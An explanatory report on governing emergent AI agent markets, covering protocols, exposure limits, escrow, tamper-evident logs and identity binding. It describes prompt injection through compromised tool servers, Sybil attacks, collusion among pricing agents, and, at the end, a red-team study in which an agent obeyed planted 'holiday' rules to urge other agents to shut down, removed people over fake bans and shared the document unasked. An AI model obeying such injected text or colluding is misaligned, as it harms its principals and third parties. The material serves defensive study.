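# Adding identity, reputation and circuit-breakers to AI agent markets that nobody designed

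## What is an AI agent market that nobody designed?

In an AI agent market, AI agents buy, sell and delegate work to one another on behalf of people and firms. These markets took shape during 2025 and 2026, after several technology companies published open protocols (shared technical rules that anyone may build on) for connecting one party's agent to another's. Each protocol has a specification and an organisation that maintains it, but the market that grows out of their combined use has neither, and nobody decides who may enter it or on what terms.

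An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, identifies an agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, the software around the model carries it out, and the model uses the outcome to plan the next step. A program that looks for a flight, finds that the price has gone up and tries the day before runs this loop, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions.

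The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The counterparty is the other party to the transaction, which may be another agent, a person or a firm. An agent may control a digital wallet, but someone else has to put money in it. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) points out that agents do not yet have money or liabilities of their own, so each agent's transactions are paid from the account of a person or company.

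### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a bookshop's agent has to get 400 catalogue entries translated into Portuguese, and the shop has no translator. The purchase could run like this:

1. The agent fetches the entries through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 as a common way for agents to reach tools and data. A program called an MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a description in ordinary language. The agent's model picks one and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Here the tool is a query to the shop's own database.
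2. The agent looks for a translator in a registry, a directory where agents or tools are listed with their addresses and skills. There are many registries under different operators, among them ERC-8004, which lives on the Ethereum blockchain. Agents sometimes enter themselves: Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, whose agents signed up to public registries and wrote their own contact page for outside agents.
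3. The two agents talk through Agent2Agent (A2A), a messaging protocol that Google published in 2025. The translation agent has an "agent card", a file with its name, address, skills and accepted login methods. The bookshop's agent reads the card and sends the entries. The translation agent opens a task, whose status moves from submitted to working to completed. Neither side sees the other's model or instructions.
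4. The translation agent asks for money through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It uses a web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"), that had lain almost idle since the 1990s. The seller's server answers the request with that code, a price and a wallet address. The buyer's software signs an authorisation for the amount and sends the request again. The server checks the signature, settles the payment on a blockchain, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar), and releases the work.

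All of this can finish in seconds without either principal learning who the other is. The protocols have optional identity features. An agent card can name a provider and require a login, and an MCP server can require authorisation. But the purchase also goes through if neither side uses these features. The translator then knows only a wallet address, the bookshop knows only a web address, and no card issuer can reverse the charge if the translation is gibberish.

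Birch says merchants face three questions about any incoming order: which agent placed it, whom the agent is acting for, and whether that person told it to place the order. Card networks have begun to identify the agent for payments they process, while x402 alone establishes none of the three.

### Emergent and permeable

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, classifies agent markets by origin and permeability. An intentional market is built for a purpose, such as a closed environment for safe experiments, while an emergent market arises as a side effect of many people adopting the technology. Permeability is how much the agent market and the human economy outside it can affect each other. An impermeable market is sealed off, and a permeable one trades freely with everything else.

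Whether a market is intentional and whether it is permeable are independent. A cryptocurrency exchange that opens a marketplace for agents has created an intentional market, and if the agents settle in tokens that anyone can swap for dollars, the market is also permeable. The paper calls all of these markets "sandbox economies", which is a little confusing because the case it treats as most worrying is not separated from the wider economy. The paper acknowledges that a fully emergent and fully permeable sandbox amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy, but it keeps the word because it draws attention to the alternatives.

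They forecast that, without a deliberate change of course, the world would get the emergent and permeable kind. They warn that trouble in such a market could spill over into the wider economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs helped drive a sudden collapse in American share prices, faster than people could react. A similar event in a permeable agent market could reach ordinary savings and businesses. Guardrails could reduce permeability, and the paper tentatively suggests a separate currency for agents as partial insulation. But permeability results from everybody's choices and no single actor controls it, so reducing it means getting many parties to act together when each would rather trade freely.

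The permeable part of the forecast already looks right, because agent activity is reaching ordinary consumer credit. Meta released a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and within the first week its users were buying so much that Meta had to ask Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

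### Three tiers of governance

Where Tomašev and colleagues classify whole markets, Reid and colleagues start from a single interaction and ask what minimum of common rules binds the two agents in it. They get three tiers:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why one side might trust the other |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which runs every agent | It knows where each agent came from |
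| Federated governance | Several organisations under an agreed framework | The framework or its operator vouches for members |
| Open environment | Nobody | It has verified something itself, or it has no reason to |

The bookshop's purchase belongs in the bottom row. It would belong in the middle row if both agents had been members of one marketplace with enforceable terms. The deploying firm has less control at each step down. It can switch off a misbehaving agent in the top tier, but in the open tier it can restrain only its own agents. Reid and colleagues advise firms in the open tier to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even one that seems cooperative at first. Participants there can still create shared safeguards by voluntarily adopting common standards and building the infrastructure to support them. But these standards bind only those who sign up, so some agents will always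 be outside them.

The report treats entry into a tier as the organisation's own decision, but a firm can also end up in the open market unintentionally, through a failure the report's glossary calls "substrate escape". This happens when an agent working under an agreed framework follows a counterparty's link or calls an outside tool, and ends up in an open environment mid-task.

### Who takes part today

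Large organisations are mostly staying out of the open agent market, so most of its agents come from elsewhere. In consultations with Australian industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms used agents internally, where staff can check the output, or in narrow customer-facing jobs with strict limits. Firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose.

Part of this market is self-hosted. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, as an open-source framework for building autonomous agents. It appeared in January 2026 and soon became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. People have used it to check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems. Hermes, a similar open-source agent, followed in March. Private users don't need a risk department's approval to run such software. Owners install their own copies,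 so there is no central customer list that could be used to count them.

Shopping agents are easier to count, because a few large companies operate them. By 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, Osmonbekov reports. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase came to over $200. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a tracker from a fraud-prevention company, gives a breakdown of the orders that agents placed with its merchants around Black Friday:

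| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23–29 November 2026 | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | Store's own web pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | Store's own web pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | Commerce protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | Store's own web pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | Store's own web pages |
| Google | 2% | Commerce protocol |

In the right-hand column, four in five orders came from agents that click through a shop's pages as a person would, with no agent on the other side. In the week of 7 September, just as Muse came out, that share was only 15%. Orders through commerce protocols may not have fallen, since Forter saw total agent orders grow sixteenfold between the start of September and the end of November. But agents that bypass those protocols accounted for the vast majority of the growth, and a safeguard that exists only inside the protocols would not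 have affected them. To change this, Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, through which consumers' agents would deal directly with businesses' agents.

Agent purchases are still a very small part of retail. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese article on Black Friday spending in America, cites Forter's data to put agents at 0.4% of online orders and 0.2% of their value. Those shares imply that the average agent order was about half the size of an ordinary one, but the article also says it was more than twice the size, so the two shares may have been calculated on different bases. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150, a share roughly 25 times lower than Huxiu's. Both estimates put agents' share of orders well under 1%, but they are too far apart to support a more precise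 figure.

Much larger numbers in the press usually measure something else. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91% in a year, but that figure counts visits, and a person presumably still decided whether to pay in most of them.

Marketplaces where agents hire one another come closest to the bookshop example. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened OKX.AI, a marketplace of this kind, on 30 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), it builds on technology that lets agents hold wallets, pay in stablecoins and keep a persistent identity, and the company aims it at crypto developers and one-person businesses. An OKX executive predicted a trillion-dollar market for agent commerce within five years, but that forecast comes from a company selling into the market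 and doesn't show how much agents now earn from one another.

### Moltbook and the problem of counting

Even a published count of agents may mean very little. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened to AI agents in early 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that its database was publicly accessible. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each. The site set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a short script could have added a million more. It also didn't check that an agent was an AI, so a person could post as one with a single web request. A few days later the site's own count had passed 1.6 million, Fortune (2026) reported, and the number of known owners was still about 17,000.

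Moltbook was a forum, not a market, but it had the beginnings of one. Agents had names and a "karma" score that served as reputation. The leaked records included every agent's login keys, so an intruder could have taken over a high-scoring agent in one step. Wiz also showed that outsiders could rewrite posts, and questioned whether votes and scores from that period were reliable. Outsiders know the number of owners only because of the security fault. If the database had been properly locked, the operator could have kept advertising 1.5 million agents. Even the figure of 17,000 owners is a count of account records, and one person can hold several.

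### Why safe agents may not make a safe market

Testing every agent on its own would not show whether the market is safe, because some failures occur only between agents. One is the cascade, in which a failure spreads from agent to agent, often through a service they share. Reid and colleagues give the example of a popular tool server that an attacker has taken over. The server still returns correct data but hides instructions in it, and agents at dozens of unconnected firms pass those instructions along in their summaries. Another is collusion, in which pricing agents that watch one another settle on high prices, even if they exchange no messages and no principal asked them to. A third is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants and can manufacture good reviews or a fake consensus. Other agents are prone to follow a fake consensus because developers train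 language models to be agreeable. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, a single persuasive adversary in a group of debating agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

People most often propose identity, reputation and circuit-breakers as safeguards for such a market. Identity here means a verifiable link between an agent's identifier and a principal who is accountable for what the agent does. Reputation is a record of an agent's past conduct that possible counterparties can check before dealing with it, and it works only while the agent keeps the same identity. A circuit-breaker is a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measured danger sign, such as one agent's spending rate or the whole market's trading volume, passes a threshold.

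## Which safeguards can be added to a market without a designer?

A firm can add some safeguards to an agent market by itself, such as a spending cap for its own agents. Other safeguards need a willing counterparty, a group that agrees on a standard, or an operator with the power to refuse entry. Published designs for safe agent markets often assume such an operator, so anyone planning a retrofit has to work out which parts can work without one.

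### Ten controls, most of which need an operator

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) set out ten market-design controls. They worry that many narrow agents, by trading skills, could together reach general intelligence before any single system does. The controls form one layer of a scheme whose other layers are safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Each layer is meant to catch what the others miss, which works only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons.

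| Control | What it would do | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Pass all traffic with the outside world through monitored gateways | An operator who controls the boundary |
| Incentives | Reward safe conduct and tax harm to others | An operator who sets and collects the tax |
| Transparency | Record actions in a log that nobody can quietly alter | Agents that keep the log |
| Circuit-breakers | Slow or halt activity past a threshold | One firm for its own agents, an operator for the market |
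| Identity | Tie each agent's key to a verified legal owner | A central directory that controls entry |
| Reputation | Block agents that breach trust and seize their stakes | An operator who can revoke access |
| Smart contracts | Pay automatically once the work passes a check | Two parties and someone or something to check |
| Roles | Limit each agent to the tools its registered role needs | An operator who controls the tools |
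| Environmental safety | Filter out hostile instructions hidden in web pages and data | One firm for its own agents |
| Runaway controls | Quarantine groups of agents whose abilities suddenly jump | An operator who can see and stop them |

Six of the ten safeguards require an operator. For example, the design's identity safeguard makes registration with a verified owner a condition of entry, but nobody controls entry to an open market. Insulation is even harder to add later, because it would keep agents away from the open internet and ordinary finance, and Muse and its rivals already shop on public websites with their owners' money.

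Tomašev and colleagues wrote the framework for a large future network, so today's market doesn't fit it. They also accept that the framework needs some central enforcement, and that this creates a new danger, because whoever captured the enforcement system could switch the safeguards off or use them against others.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, start from the individual pieces. They propose technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside the agent, much as traffic lights and speed cameras sit outside the driver. These have three functions:

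- **Attribution** links actions and other information to an agent, its user or someone else. It covers identity binding, certificates about an agent's properties, and IDs for individual running copies of an agent.
- **Interaction** shapes how agents deal with others. Examples are separate channels for agent traffic on a website, oversight layers through which a person can step in, shared message protocols, and devices that hold agents to their commitments.
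- **Response** detects and remedies harm, through incident reports and through rollbacks, which undo what an agent did.

The paper's discussion of adoption is its most useful part for a retrofit. An agent ID does nothing until other parties recognise it, but oversight layers and rollbacks help a firm with a malfunctioning agent even if few others use them. Rollbacks are limited in the open market because a firm can undo its agent's changes to its own database but can't recover a stablecoin payment from a stranger's wallet.

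### Who can put each control in place

Reid and colleagues divide governance in open environments into what a firm can enforce over its own agents, what holds among participants who opt in, and what no party can provide. Adding a row for two counterparties and another for the operators of shared services gives a finer sorting:

| Who can act | Controls | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| One deployer | Exposure limits, human approval of large purchases, filtering of tool output, its own logs | Every other firm's agents |
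| Two counterparties | Escrow, signed confirmation of terms, a price for each request | Harm to third parties |
| A voluntary group | Identity standards, certification, incident sharing | Agents whose owners don't join |
| Operator of a shared service | Entry checks, registered roles, uniform charges, halts, collusion monitoring | Dealings that bypass the service |
| Nobody at present | Identity for every agent, a halt across all platforms, a full map of who deals with whom, insulation | Not applicable: these would cover the whole market |

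Coverage grows down the table, and so does the number of parties who have to agree.

### Exposure limits

An exposure limit caps what a principal can lose through its own agents. The bookshop could set one up like this:

1. The shop decides how much its agent may spend with any one new counterparty, say $100, and in total per day, say $500.
2. It puts both caps in the payment software, where the agent's model can't override them.
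3. Before each payment, the software reads the current caps and adds the new amount to the running totals.
4. If either total would exceed its cap, the software refuses to sign and alerts a person.

The caps need to be read afresh each time because they can change during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the figure to $10,000 partway through the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit.

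The daily cap also protects a firm more than the cap per counterparty does. A fraudster with ten wallets looks like ten counterparties and could take $100 through each, but the daily cap stops the loss at $500. Exposure limits are therefore one of the few controls that work against a Sybil attack without any identity system. However, they protect only the firm that sets them. A fraud that takes $500 from each of 2,000 firms collects $1 million without breaching anyone's limit.

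### Escrow that pays when the work passes

Exposure limits make a bad deal affordable, while escrow tries to stop the bad seller from being paid at all. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard form of escrow for agents on Ethereum. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, holds the money, and an evaluator decides who gets it. For the bookshop, with a price of $80, it would go as follows:

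1. The shop's agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator. The job is "open".
2. The two sides agree on the price and the shop pays $80 into the contract. The job is "funded".
3. The translation agent submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file does). The job is "submitted", and the shop can no longer cancel it by itself.
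4. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the translator. If the evaluator rejects the work, the shop gets its money back.
5. If the deadline passes with no decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the shop.

The draft also allows "hooks", extra code that runs before or after a step. A hook could check the translator's identity before the shop pays in, or write the outcome to a reputation registry. The refund after the deadline is exempt from hooks, so a faulty hook can't block it.

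The evaluator is the weak point. The draft lets the shop name itself as evaluator, so it could reject a good translation, take the refund and keep the work. An outside evaluator removes that incentive but creates other risks. *SoK* (2026; short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of security in agent commerce, lists four: a seller bribes the evaluator, one party floods the pool with fake evaluators, the seller and evaluator are secretly the same party, or an attacker gets a transaction in first and substitutes its own evaluator.

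Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in a separate survey whose title also begins with *SoK*, tested the escrow code on document tasks into which they had built faults. When the contract relied on the evaluator's address alone, it paid for all 12 submissions that failed the requirements and only 8 of the 16 that met them. Adding an automatic check of the work eliminated the wrong payments, but 8 good submissions still went unpaid because the evaluator never ran the check. When the provider could trigger the check, all 16 good submissions were paid. Because the researchers chose the faults, these counts show which failures are possible and which repairs work, but do not measure how often real evaluators fail.

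The repair also depends on a rule that a computer can apply. Software can confirm that 400 entries came back in Portuguese, but deciding whether they read well takes judgement. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using an AI judge from an independent body for this. Such a judge can be manipulated too, and a panel of judges that all run on the same model adds less than it seems to, because they may make the same mistakes. For work of this kind, escrow mostly means that the bookshop has to trust the evaluator instead of the translator. That may still be an improvement, because one well-known evaluator is easier to check than thousands of sellers.

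### A small charge on each request

Automated requests cost almost nothing to send, so an agent can profit from sending millions even if nearly all fail. Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on transactions between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades, though they warn that these carry risks. Sellers could already collect such charges through the x402 payment protocol.

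Let *p* be the chance that a request succeeds, *g* the gain from a success, *k* the sender's own cost per request and *c* the charge per request. A sender expects to profit only if *pg* is greater than *k* + *c*, so a charge above *pg* − *k* deters it.

Suppose a mass sender spends $0.00005 per request and earns $20 from one request in every 100,000. Each request brings in $0.0002 on average, for a profit of $0.00015, so ten million requests make $1,500. A charge of a tenth of a cent per request would add $10,000 in costs and turn that profit into a loss of $8,500.

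Three other senders serve as comparisons. A careful fraudster sends only 100,000 requests, with the same cost and $20 prize, but succeeds once in every 1,000. The bookshop sends five requests to each of 40 translators and saves $10 by comparing quotes. An honest price-watching agent makes 100,000 requests a month and saves its owner $50.

| Sender | Requests | Gain with no charge | Gain at 0.1 cent each | Gain at 2 cents each |
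|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass sender | 10,000,000 | $1,500 | −$8,500 | −$198,500 |
| Careful fraudster | 100,000 | $1,995 | $1,895 | −$5 |
| Bookshop | 200 | $10 | $9.80 | $6 |
| Price-watcher | 100,000 | $50 | −$50 | −$1,950 |

At a tenth of a cent per request, the bookshop loses 20 cents and the mass sender gives up, but the fraudster is barely affected and the honest price-watcher has to stop. A charge high enough to deter the fraudster would take 40% of what the bookshop saves. A flat charge therefore works well against floods of nearly worthless requests, but does little to separate fraud from honest work that needs many requests.

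It has an advantage over reputation because new names don't help an attacker. An attacker pays the same total with a thousand identities as with one, unless the seller gives each newcomer some free requests.

Any seller can charge for quotes on its own server, but it may lose enquiries to a rival that doesn't. Only an operator could impose the same charge across the market. Buyers also take on a small risk when they pay first. In the x402 tests by Sun and colleagues, upfront payment stopped sellers from working unpaid, but buyers lost their money when the service then failed.

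### Tamper-evident logs

A log lets someone reconstruct a failure afterwards, provided that its keeper couldn't rewrite it first. The standard technique is to chain the entries by including in each one a hash of the entry before. Changing an old entry then alters its hash, which no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The keeper could still recompute the chain from the altered entry onwards. To expose such a rewrite, the keeper regularly gives the latest hash to someone else, such as the counterparty or a public blockchain, and anyone can later compare that copy with the log.

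In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for a self-governing agent economy, an agent must publish a single hash covering its whole record of each task before anyone evaluates the result, so it can't invent a better record once it learns that the result is in dispute.

A chained log proves that nobody changed an entry, but not that the entry was true or that the agent recorded everything. The log also needs attribution, meaning a way to identify who is behind each wallet. Without it, the bookshop can show that a certain wallet sent gibberish but has no one to complain to.

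### Incident sharing

Logs become more useful when firms share what they find in them. Suppose one firm discovers that a popular tool server is sending hidden instructions. It reports the server's address, the affected version and a copy of the instructions to a shared hub. Other members search their own logs for calls to that server, block it and check what their agents did afterwards. Reid and colleagues recommend such sharing even where the participants have no common identity system.

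It is hard to decide who may read the reports, because a description of a working attack also helps attackers. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict access to vetted human overseers and approved monitoring systems. In an open market, that would probably exclude people who run OpenClaw at home, even though their agents may call the same server. One compromise would be to publish the list of servers to block but keep the attack details private. Members would also have to attach evidence to their reports, because otherwise a seller could get a rival blocked by filing a false one.

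### Monitoring who deals with whom

Some misconduct doesn't show up in any single firm's logs. Suppose agent A pays agent B $100 for a report, B pays C $100 for data, and C pays A $100 for advice. Each payment looks like a normal sale and each agent gains a satisfied customer, but all three end up with the money they started with. An analyst can find such a loop by drawing a network with agents as points and payments as lines, then searching it for circles. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this method, and also suggest searching for clusters of supposedly independent agents whose prices move together.

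Ruan and Zhang apply a similar idea to voting. Agents in AgentCity rank all the proposals on a ballot, and software flags pairs of agents whose rankings are suspiciously alike. Their planned test uses five agents that submit identical rankings, which they acknowledge is the easiest case to detect. The software may miss smaller groups, or groups that coordinate only when the stakes are high.

Both methods need a view of the whole network. A marketplace operator has one, but Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment no platform sits between the participants. Public blockchains provide part of that view, since anyone can trace x402 payments that settle on them. But they don't show the messages that went with the payments or who owns the wallets, and they may show no payments between sellers that arrive at high prices just by watching one another. Publishing the rules also lets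 capable agents learn to stay just under a known threshold. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the triggers secret and change them, which again requires an operator the participants trust.

### Would safer agents lose business?

All of these checks take time and money. Tomašev and colleagues note, as an objection to their own framework, that safer agents may lose to cheaper ones that skip the checks. Buyers who can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one have no reason to pay more, so the safe ones leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection, and the usual example is used cars, where buyers who can't spot the bad ones won't pay enough for the good ones.

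They reply that certification would make safety visible, so certified agents could charge more. Suppose an uncertified translator charges $80 and ruins one job in ten, while a certified one charges $84 and ruins one in fifty. If a ruined job costs the bookshop $80, hiring the certified translator saves it $6.40 on average for an extra $4. Chan and colleagues add that companies may want such assurances before they hand valuable tasks to agents at all. Many large firms still stay out of the open market, so the customers most willing to pay for certification may not have arrived yet.

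But the bookshop will pay extra only to avoid harm to itself. If the cheaper translator's main fault is that it passes hidden instructions on to other firms' agents, the shop gains nothing by paying the $4. The incentive to pay a premium to prevent harm to third parties has to come from somewhere else, such as legal liability, an insurer's conditions or a tax. Certificates also have to be accurate, and the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance.

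*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) offers a formal proof that agents earn more by becoming more robust. The design sorts agents into tiers by how well they withstand adversarial tests, and agents in higher tiers may take on larger contracts. However, the proof assumes that higher tiers pay more per task, which is the point in dispute. The profit formula also omits the cost of the tests and of becoming robust, although Baxi acknowledges elsewhere that the full tests are expensive. Baxi also says that the result weakens if most demand is for bottom-tier work or if too many agents qualify for the top tier, and that it shouldn't be taken for granted in young or highly concentrated markets. Today's market is young, and three products placed nine in ten of the agent orders that Forter tracked in late November.

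So the premium is plausible where buyers bear the damage themselves and can trust the certificate. But it gives little reason to expect the market to deal with cascades or collusion without outside pressure.

### Could existing agents join a market with founding rules?

In both AgentCity and the Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy, someone writes the rules before the first trade. Existing agents could join either one, though joining one would take more effort than joining the other.

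Third-party agents can join and leave AgentCity, provided that each registers a responsible human principal and deposits a stake. By the time they join, AgentCity already has founding contracts, which no agent can change, and four "clerk" agents supplied by the system. The clerks are assumed to be trustworthy, and they handle tasks such as registration and turning approved proposals into contracts. An OpenClaw owner who accepted these terms could keep the same agent but would have to adapt it to AgentCity's procedures. The institutions also need funding. Ruan and Zhang estimate that, with default settings, the treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so its managers would have to adjust the rules to keep it solvent.

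Baxi's design has stricter requirements for existing agents. Registration requires a hash of the agent's architecture and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and any change to them cancels the certificate. Someone who runs an open-weight model can compute that hash, but a firm that rents a model never sees the weights. The provider would have to supply the hash, and the agent would need new tests after every model update. Members could earn money only from tasks that software can check, which rules out much of the bookshop's translation work.

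Joining would also cover only part of what an agent does. The Comprehension-Gated design caps an agent's total penalties under its active contracts, but it counts only contracts inside the system, so the agent could take on unlimited obligations elsewhere. Baxi compares the result to a regulated stock exchange beside a looser private market, and expects the system's better record to attract valuable work over time. The rule that members may delegate a task only to agents certified for it might help, because it would give suppliers a reason to get certified. But while the system is small, the rule would also discourage joining by cutting members off from most of the agents they could otherwise hire.

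Neither design has yet been shown to work. Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots with five agents when they published, and Baxi leaves simulation and trial deployment to future work. Even a successful trial would test the rules only on agents whose owners had agreed to them, and an owner who plans to cheat has little reason to register a name and put down a deposit.

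## How can an agent be tied to a person or firm that answers for it?

An agent can keep the same identifier for years without anyone knowing who runs it. For example, if the wallet that collected the translator's fee turns up again next month, the bookshop can assume it is dealing with the same party, but it still has nobody to complain to. Identity binding ties the agent to a person or firm. Chan and colleagues split it into two steps, checking a legal identity and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, and they compare it to a car's number plate. A witness who notes the plate can recognise the car again, but only the vehicle registry connects it to a driver. Most witnesses can't search the registry, and an agent's owner could likewise stay hidden from everyone except, say, a court.

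Engineers have separately built or proposed the parts of such a link. To see how they would fit together, suppose the bookshop orders its Portuguese translation again for $80, but this time the translator asks who is ordering before it starts work.

### A key pair and a signed request

The shop's software first generates a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The shop keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone may have the public key and can use it to check those signatures but not to produce them.

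Moltbook used a weaker method, in which an agent logs in by sending a secret string, called a token, with every request. Tokens leaked from Moltbook's database. If the site had stored only public keys, the leak would not have let anyone pose as an agent.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard for signing automated web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the September draft, which works as follows:

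1. The shop publishes its public key in a small file, called a key directory, at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. When the agent contacts the translator's site, its software adds three headers (lines of information that travel with a web request). They give the address of the key directory, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the signature.
3. The translator's server fetches the directory, finds the key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy so that it doesn't have to fetch the directory every time.
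4. The server logs the directory's address as the agent's identifier.

Because the identifier is the address, not the key, the shop can replace its key and still be recognized. It publishes the new key beside the old one, then removes the old one. The method also works on ordinary web pages, so it could cover agents like Muse that click through a shop's site without using a commerce protocol.

Meunier and Major say that a valid signature shows only that somebody with a key published at a particular address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The draft doesn't try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

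The signature may also cover less than a merchant would expect. At minimum it covers the name of the site and the address of the key directory, and the recommended lifetime is up to 24 hours. Until such a minimal signature expires, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to another request to the same site, with different contents. An agent can also sign a hash of the contents, but the draft doesn't require this, so a translator taking paid orders should require it.

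### A credential from an issuer

The key now leads to a web domain, which anybody can rent for a few dollars. A credential is a short document, signed by a third party called the issuer, that links the key to a company and has an expiry date. The issuer checks the shop's company registration before signing. The agent shows this document and signs a fresh random number with its private key, so a thief who copied only the document can't use it. The translator needs the issuer's public key to check the document but doesn't have to contact the issuer.

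A credential, unlike a self-description, has been independently checked. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A site could use this file to find out whom to contact about a malfunction, but a fraudster can fill one in as easily as the bookshop can.

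*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available standards, covers credentials that name both the agent and its owner. It also reports an industry group's advice that every identity issued to software should have an owner of record in an authoritative registry. A company's IT department can keep such a registry for its own agents, but nobody keeps one for the open market.

### A record of what the principal allowed

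A credential shows whom the agent acts for, but not what that person told it to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

Many agents now simply log in as their owners, so a site's records can't distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommends tokens that name the user and the agent separately. For purchases it describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records called mandates. The bookshop would need two:

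- An intent mandate states the instruction, for example "translate 400 entries into Portuguese for at most $100".
- A cart mandate states the actual purchase, with this translator at $80. The owner signs it, or the agent produces it if the purchase meets the conditions of the intent mandate exactly.

If the shop later denies placing the order, the translator can produce both.

Agents also delegate to other agents. Suppose the bookshop's agent gives a proofreading agent $20 of its budget. The proofreader's authority should be narrower than the first agent's, and a seller should be able to trace it back to the shop. The first agent can ask a central server for a narrower token, which makes cancellation easier but adds delay. Or it can use Macaroons, a token format that lets the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Each new restriction goes into a hash that replaces the token's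 previous signature, so the next holder can't remove it.

Some designs also keep passwords and payment credentials away from the agent. An intermediary holds them and checks that the principal allowed the requested action before performing it. Someone who tricks the agent then can't get it to reveal a reusable password, but may still get it to request a bad purchase within its limits.

### The counterparty's check

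*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets the goal that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. For the bookshop's order, the translator's software would:

1. check the request's signature against the key directory;
2. check the issuer's signature on the credential, its expiry date and that it names the same key;
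3. check that the shop signed the mandate and that an $80 translation fits its terms;
4. find out whether anyone has cancelled the key, the credential or the mandate;
5. record the mandate as used, so that nobody can present a copy for a second order.

The translator can do the first three checks from documents, but checking for cancellation or reuse requires knowing what has happened since they were signed. Suppose two translators each ask for $80 at the same moment, against the shop's $100 limit. Each order fits the limit by itself, so both would pass. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets aside part of the limit before it issues a permission that works only once, so the second order would fail. This requires the shop, or a service it pays, to keep an up-to-date record that every seller can reach.

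The bookshop would want the same checks on the translator. If they had been in place for the first purchase, the bookshop could have traced a gibberish translation to a named firm and not only to a wallet.

### The agent behind a key can change

If every check passes, the translator knows that an issuer linked this key to a named company, that the company signed a spending limit, and that someone holding the key placed an order within that limit. That gives the translator somebody to invoice or sue. The checks don't show which software used the key, because the shop can switch to a cheaper model, rewrite the agent's instructions or connect a new tool without changing the key.

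Outsiders can change an agent's instructions too. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. An OpenClaw agent takes its operating instructions from text files that it can edit. One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, persuaded it to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" with special rules, such as a day on which Ash should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It also removed people from the server because of a fake list of bans, and shared the document with other agents without being asked.

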